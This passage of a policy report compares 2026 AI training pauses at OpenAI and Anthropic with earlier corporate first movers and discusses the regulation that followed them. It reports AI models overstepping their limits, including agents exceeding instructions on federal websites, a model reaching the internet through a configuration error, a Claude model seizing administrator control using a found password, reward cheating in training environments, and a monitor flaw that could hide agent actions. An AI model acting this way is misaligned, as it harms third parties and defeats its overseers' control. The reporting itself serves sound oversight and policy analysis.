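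On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

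OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

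The September pause was shorter but wider, covering reinforcement learning and internal use of all the company's frontier models. Accounts differ on its cause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began around 20 September, several days before the disclosure about federal websites, so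 the research model is the likelier cause.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to reach the live internet, and the company closed them before it resumed training. Outsiders did not confirm that the repairs were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

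In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model, saying it was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The decision therefore delayed an update by less than two months, during which customers could still use the original Astra.

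### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused external tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

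By then both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed. Some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software, and Anthropic did not say when they would return to use.

Anthropic had sounded less worried twelve days earlier, when it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Its own pause of training environments was probably under way then or had just ended. Anthropic may have seen a difference between withdrawing some environments and stopping whole training runs. But a pause cannot put pressure on competitors or legislators if they don't know about it.

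Some of Anthropic's restraint came before the summer's incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because some environments rewarded models for cheating and its reviewers could not keep up. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features until they met set conditions.

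On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN also reports that Anthropic recently suspended the public release of new frontier models.

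| Company | What it stopped or delayed | What came before | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face hack | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face hack and concerns about Astra | Until 28 August | Ended |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Unauthorised access during evaluations | Ended by 31 August | Ended |
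| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised access during evaluations | Several weeks | Mostly ended by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days | Ended 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about whether it kept to its instructions | Never released | Replaced by GPT-6.2 |
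| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Continuing |

### What the pauses cost

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure only for monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Unlike the pause, this extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI keeps monitoring, and a competitor that monitors less avoids it.

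Anthropic mainly loses time. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. But the next model may be less than six weeks late. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers who had worked on expanding the models' capabilities have also moved to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. These moves could slow Anthropic for more than six weeks.

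Both companies continued to attract investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, less than four months after it disclosed the unauthorised access. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price in the week before Amodei announced the delay, so their rise on the news partly reversed an earlier loss. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. It had postponed its listing until 2027, but it may have had other reasons.

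The announced pauses applied to training, testing and unreleased models, so neither company had to take a product off the market. The pauses disadvantaged each company mainly by giving competitors time to catch up, so the size of the disadvantage depends on what competitors were doing. In August and September, both leading companies were slowing parts of their work at the same time.

### Promises to pause

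In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops more dangerous models. It dropped its pledge to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

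The November delay appears to go beyond that weaker promise, since Amodei describes a race in which nobody has much of a lead. But the decision applied to one model, and Anthropic could decide differently about the next. Competitors and legislators therefore can't rely on it as they could on a fixed commitment.

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra did follow a standing policy. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives such policies some legal force by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A slowdown that a company's framework requires may therefore be less voluntary than it looks. But companies can rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise its own.

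### What the companies asked for

In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to do roughly what it had just started doing itself. *Pacing our model development* called for amending SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The amendment would make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI already pays for, but it would not make anyone pause. On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

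The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also from August, asked for coordination across the industry. Axios described it as a joint effort by all the frontier companies, but Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. A letter from employees commits a company to much less than one from the company itself. Anthropic did say, as a company, that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

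Amodei's November essay went beyond his September request for outside evaluators and proposed five principles, summarised by UA.News, for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before each new training run, before using it internally and before selling it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. The proposals also include evaluators working inside each company and "speed limits" on development.

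This would require much more than OpenAI's August request. A government with the power to block releases could force a competitor to do what OpenAI did voluntarily with GPT-6.1 Astra. Requiring a risk assessment before training could lead to a delay like Anthropic's, but only if the law also set consequences for failing it.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. The two companies agree that governments should act, but they have not agreed on a rule.

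### How governments responded

The table shows the main American responses and whether each came before the summer pauses. Three of the six did, and none of the responses in force requires a developer to stop training unless its own safety framework does.

| Response | Before the summer pauses? | Does it bind competitors? | Does it require similar restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, the largest developers | Only if a company's own framework does |
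| House bills on frontier safety | Yes, at least some | Not unless they become law | No, mainly compulsory risk frameworks |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Yes, reportedly | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Not unless it becomes law | Yes, and far more |
| US–China talks | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No, it is voluntary | No |

Congress was already working on frontier AI before OpenAI announced its August pause. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one of the bills that would make developers adopt a framework for managing risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 27 July 2026) said that H.R. 9925 could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier models. The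 pauses did not prompt these bills, though they may help them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. An inquiry can lead to action against particular companies, but it does not by itself set a standard for the industry.

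Only one proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would require a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed it on 23 September, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

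OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, chose which work to stop and when to resume. The bill would stop nearly all such work at every company, with no fixed end date. It would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields, a limit neither company has imposed on itself. Both versions of the bill are in committee. They appeared after the August pauses, but also after the hacks that led to the pauses, so the timing doesn't show that the companies' restraint inspired the bill.

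President Trump has resisted binding limits. In September, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. The agreement could eventually matter to companies that fear losing ground to Chinese developers, but it does not require either country's companies to slow down. Soon afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

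On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The accord may make companies' safety practices more alike, but it is not an industry-wide rule, and it could even help prevent one if legislators decide that it is enough.

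### The new Congress

The November elections changed the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who helped introduce the superintelligence bill, wants a pause on advanced AI to top her party's agenda on its first day in control.

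Democrats still could not pass a bill alone. It would normally need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

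Wiblin thinks the first hurdle can probably be cleared. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for action on AI. Wiblin cites a poll in which four in five Americans, and nearly the same share of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slowed development. But he expects a veto to be very hard to overcome unless Congress weakens the rules or public concern grows. Supporters could also attach AI provisions to bills needed to keep the government running, which a president is more reluctant to veto.

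In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined fear of powerful AI with local objections to data centres, and the election was not a vote on pausing AI. Voters also approved more than 40 measures restricting data centres. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy projects bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centres' costs.

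Congress may also restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrive in January. The immediate cause was a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia over possible sales to China, unrelated to the pauses. But tighter controls could protect American developers that slow down, by making it harder for Chinese competitors to take advantage.

Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. State laws do not need the president's signature, and a law in a large state can affect any developer that does business there. Wiblin thinks supermajorities in Congress might support protecting employees who report dangers, requiring companies to tell Congress about incidents, and mandating "kill switches" that can shut a system down. Lawmakers would still have to specify when a developer must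 use the switch.

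## Where an AI pause matches the cases and where it does not

In early December 2026, the first AI pauses were only a few months old, too recent to judge by whether regulation had followed. We can still compare the conditions AI companies face with those the earlier first movers faced.

| Condition | Johnson & Johnson (1982) | DuPont | StarKist | Liggett | 3M | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
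| Substitute | Sealed packages, on sale | Known, partly tested by 1990 | Other tuna, on sale | None, and none needed | Ready for some uses | Existing models on sale, safer training unproven |
| First mover's market share | 35 percent of painkillers | Largest CFC producer | Largest canner | 2 percent | 80–90 percent of world output | Large, but can shift within weeks |
| Could competitors fill the gap? | Yes, at once | Yes | They made the same pledge | No gap, since it kept selling | Not quickly | Yes, within weeks or months |
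| Regulator with authority | FDA | Governments, through a treaty | None until Congress acted | Courts hearing state lawsuits | EPA, once production stopped | California, for companies' own frameworks |
| Could outsiders verify the act? | Yes | Yes | Only with observers on boats | Yes, a signed contract | Yes | Barely |
| Visible harm | Seven deaths | Measured ozone loss | Film of dying dolphins | Smokers' illnesses | PFOS in blood, deaths of young rats | Hacked computer systems |
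| Rivals abroad | Unimportant | Strong | Foreign boats | Unimportant | Few at first | Chinese developers, months behind |
| Did a rule repay the first mover? | Through restored trust | Possibly, through substitutes | It protected the label | Yes, with an exemption | Very little | Depends on the rule |

Liggett had 2 percent of the market, and its case shows that a first mover does not need a large share if it has evidence to offer. DuPont and 3M influenced rules by giving up a product, and each was the largest producer of its product. Dialogue Earth puts DuPont's share of the CFC market in the late 1970s at 25 percent.

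The harm from AI is visible but limited so far. In one incident, a testing partner mistakenly left an Anthropic model connected to the internet. The model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and gained access to someone's personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). When governments acted on CFCs, they could not name anyone killed by ozone loss, but they had measurements of the loss itself. The worst harms people fear from AI have not begun.

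### What could stand in for a more capable model

A pause leaves existing models on sale, so customers go without improvements only while it lasts. But they seem to value improvements. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that many users pay extra for quality, and that developers hesitate to rely on some models that cost almost nothing.

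This doesn't show how much customers would lose from a six-week wait, since they may just choose the newest version available. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models mainly attract new users while others mainly take users from competitors. Customers probably lose more when the delayed model would have done something no existing model can do.

Some governments and companies want stronger AI than their rivals have, and they can't get it from an existing model that their rivals can also buy. A refrigerator, by contrast, meets its owner's need for cold food regardless of what other people own.

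Narrower systems might do some of the work of frontier models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed banning the largest training runs outside an international body, and argued that most AI development could continue. But general models already do specialised work. For example, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computing task. A narrow system might match it at circuit design, but someone would have to build another for each field.

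The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a safer way to train an equally capable model. Anthropic is using its delay to look for one. It is revising its training environments and data, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). At best, such methods are known but not ready to use. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but did not plan to sell it until the end of 1990.

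Toxicologists also had established ways to test a refrigerant, and the chemical did not change while they studied it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A safety method that works on today's model may therefore fail on the next one.

Jehn (2026) writes that the big CFC producers backed the phase-out only after they had found substitutes. If that is right, AI companies are unlikely to support strict limits yet. But Dugoua found that most of the innovation in substitutes came after governments had signed the treaty, which suggests that a binding AI rule could speed up research on safer training. A six-week delay at one company gives its competitors much less reason to do that research.

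### How quickly competitors could take over

The leading developers' models are close in ability. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score of overall ability, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 in November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed models by about four months.

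Customers can also switch providers quickly. In July, Anthropic had 65.1 percent of spending on a platform run by the software company Vercel, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). In late October, Google accounted for about a quarter of combined Google and Anthropic sales on OpenRouter. It overtook Anthropic a month later, soon after launching Neon at 25 percent below the price of Opus 5.5, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

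Data from these platforms overstates how easily customers switch, because the platforms exist to let developers change models. Many of the apps in Fradkin's study used several models at once. Large companies may be slower to switch. Zonebourse cites an estimate that Anthropic receives 55 percent of large companies' spending on direct access to models, compared with 9 percent for Google.

3M's competitors would have had to make five to ten times as much POSF to replace its output. A competitor of Anthropic needs more chips to serve more customers, but it already has a model of similar quality. The cheapest models have already taken much of the volume. In June, Anthropic was the only American company among the five whose models processed the most text on OpenRouter, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*.

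According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The November delay is shorter and affects an earlier stage of development.

Unlike CFC producers, AI developers that follow the leader learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. They train on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation, and adopt methods the leader has already shown to work. The article estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

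If American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six months less progress to copy, and the gap between them might hardly change. If American companies instead limited their own computing power, ChinaTalk expects they would lose some but not all of their lead.

This argument is about a slowdown across the United States. If only Anthropic paused, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI or Google instead. Anthropic also says early evidence shows that its new defences have cut the data others collect through distillation by 90 to 99 percent. If those defences last, followers could copy little even without a pause.

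### Checking that a company has stopped

An AI pause is harder for outsiders to verify than the closure of a chemical production line. When a chemical company closes a line, it stops buying raw materials, its customers look for another supplier, and inspectors can see that the equipment is idle. An AI company that stops training a model can use the same chips to serve customers and later go back to training, so its data centre may look equally busy throughout. Customers can't notice a missing product either, because the company has not made it yet.

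Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it listed its shares. In it, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model by more than a month, apparently the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably moved the date, but the evidence still comes only from the company.

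Anthropic's 14-day wait would be even harder to check, because the company can still use the new model for safety and security research and decides which experiments are allowed. Some of that research, such as finding a better way to detect errors in a training program, could also help make later models more capable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking data centres in two steps. Inspectors would first rule out equipment that could not support a large training run, then confirm that the remaining chips were not being used for one. The size of the run serves as a proxy for danger because nobody understands AI's dangers well enough to ban only the dangerous work.

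Limits on chips may not be enough if better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore lists 28 possible ways for governments to verify restrictions on research as well, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use. The methods are meant for international agreements, but several would be easier for a government to use on its own companies.

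StarKist faced the most similar problem of the five cases, and the law addressed it by putting observers aboard the boats. Embedded evaluators could do the same job at AI companies. METR, one of the organisations that reviewed OpenAI's safeguards, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic this autumn, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. AI companies currently lose very little by limiting evaluators' access, whereas a tuna boat lost the dolphin-safe label if it refused an observer.

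### Whether a rule would repay the first mover

OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

In the earlier two-firm example, a rule leaves the first mover better off than before it acted only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. Suppose monitoring raises a developer's unit cost by 20 percent, from 20 to 24. OpenAI's 20 percent figure covers only the computing used to run monitored models, so the true increase is probably smaller. The next table shows the first mover's profit with and without a foreign competitor.

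| | No foreign competitor | Foreign competitor outside the rule | Foreign competitor under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitors | 711 | 400 | 400 |
| First mover monitors alone | 576 | 289 | 289 |
| Rule adds 20 percent to the cost of every rival it covers | 642 | 324 | 361 |
| Increase in those rivals' costs at which the first mover breaks even | 40 percent | 60 percent | 30 percent |

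If one foreign competitor is outside the rule, the domestic rival's cost needs to rise by three times the first mover's extra cost instead of twice, because the foreign company takes some of the customers that the domestic rival loses. If the rule covers both rivals, each one's cost needs to rise by only one and a half times the first mover's extra cost. The example assumes that all three companies sell equally good products, so it overstates the effect of a foreign developer whose models are six months behind.

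The CFC producers had a treaty to deal with foreign competition. Najam, quoted in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, argues that leading American and European companies faced growing competition from Mexico, India, China and South Africa. The American and European companies already had the expertise to switch from CFCs, so they expected limits to hurt their competitors more. An American AI law could not restrict what Chinese developers do at home. Export controls on chips might do so indirectly, and Diario TI reported that Amodei wants them to accompany domestic rules.

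Amodei's proposed law probably would not raise American competitors' costs by more than twice as much as Anthropic's. Testing and embedded evaluators are mostly fixed costs, which would not raise prices. Tech Trenches argues that a newly listed company with $81 billion can bear these costs much more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would help Anthropic mainly by making it harder for a newcomer to reach it.

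The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next is harder to explain as an attempt to burden rivals. It would most hurt companies that rely heavily on their own AI for research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's prospectus makes this kind of self-improvement the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic may therefore be asking for a rule that would hurt it more than some of its competitors.

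Investors' reaction is weak evidence of whether they expect the delay to pay off. Anthropic's shares rose on the day the delay became news, but MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that afternoon, which forced index funds to buy.

A rule that required every company to pause might not make up for what the first mover lost either. If it gave no credit for earlier pauses, a company that had already stopped for six weeks would have to stop again. A chemical company that cut CFC production before 1986 had the same problem, because the treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels.

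### Pauses, exits and the rules they resemble

DuPont and 3M gave up products permanently, whereas an AI company that pauses intends to resume once it has better safeguards, much as Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol capsules back in a sealed package. Anthropic has made only a conditional promise to stop for good. Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Like DuPont's 1975 promise to stop making CFCs, this promise lets the company judge the evidence itself.

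The proposals for AI rules also resemble different parts of the earlier cases.

| Proposed AI rule | Closest historical rule | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and safeguards before release | FDA packaging rule | Sealed packages were cheap and ready |
| Embedded evaluators | Observers on tuna boats | Boats needed them only to use the label |
| Risk assessment before training, with power to block | EPA's 90-day notice for new uses of PFOS | American companies had stopped making PFOS |
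| Wait before using a model to improve the next | None | None of the five rules imposed a temporary halt |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | London amendments on CFCs | CFCs were already on sale |

The PFOS rule is especially relevant to limits on future models because EPA found it much easier to stop a chemical from coming back than to ban one that companies were using. Similarly, a limit on models more capable than any now in use would not take a product from anyone. This is an argument for setting such limits early, before customers depend on those models.

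But EPA could name the chemicals it wanted to restrict, while Amodei's essay gives no values for its capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. AI companies are also working hard to build more capable models, whereas no American company was trying to replace 3M as a maker of PFOS.

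A rule based on safeguards could still lead to a pause if it stopped companies from continuing without them, depending on its details. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a rule would rarely have required a delay like Anthropic's own. Amodei's November proposals are much stronger, but his essay names no bill or sponsor.

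### Comparisons with the Montreal Protocol

Several authors have compared AI with the Montreal Protocol, though they mostly discuss the treaty rather than DuPont's sacrifice. The MAGIC proposal cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as an example of governments agreeing to replace a dangerous technology, but it does not consider whether a ban on large training runs would be politically feasible. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) draws on the treaty's mix of incentives and penalties for the related problem of cyber threats.

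*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement about the danger, identifiable alternatives, and financial help for countries that would otherwise have lost out. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more varied organisations and has more immediate effects on competition. Of the conditions it lists, AI most clearly lacks an identifiable alternative.

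Tom Dlal, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the Montreal Protocol as a guide to harder problems such as AI. He calls it "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few companies made CFCs in a small number of plants and could easily switch. Another writer replied that a handful of companies, all in one country, also build the leading AI models. Both overstate their case, Dlal because replacing CFCs took years of difficult research, and the other writer because Chinese AI developers are only months behind.

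*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that nuclear power is a better comparison. It says regulators could concentrate on five to ten large companies, and that many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on only one to three companies. International controls on nuclear equipment cover goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Having so few AI companies and chip suppliers would help governments enforce a rule, but it doesn't make one company's voluntary pause any more likely to lead to one.

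In Jehn's account of the Protocol, companies also played a smaller part. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States limited CFCs before the global agreement, largely because their citizens were worried. On this view, a state such as California could be a more important first mover for AI than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The case that comes closest

The best argument that an AI pause could lead to a rule is that there are few leading developers, their models have caused incidents, and two of the developers are asking for regulation. The developers also share a reputation. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its competitors to be careful, much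 as Johnson & Johnson wanted people to trust every brand of medicine.

Unlike DuPont's pledge, Liggett's evidence or 3M's exit, a short pause gives officials little that they need. A six-week delay mainly shows that a company can survive a delay of that length. Legislators may find the companies' disclosures about their models' break-ins more useful than the pauses, because the disclosures help show what a law should prevent.

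The 1982 Tylenol recall is therefore the closest match to the pauses of 2026. In both, frightening incidents came before most of the restraint, the companies planned to resume after improving their safeguards, competitors were ready to take their customers, and the companies supported federal standards. The match is weaker for Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei says no incident prompted. Of the five first movers, however, Johnson & Johnson probably had the least influence on the rule through its restraint.

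The recall also had advantages that the AI pauses lack. The FDA could issue a packaging rule within weeks, and Johnson & Johnson could protect a bottle for 2.4 cents. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, according to UA.News, but nobody knows what it would cost to make the next model safe or how to prove that it is safe. DuPont would become the better comparison if a leading developer gave up a whole class of more capable systems and let outsiders verify this.
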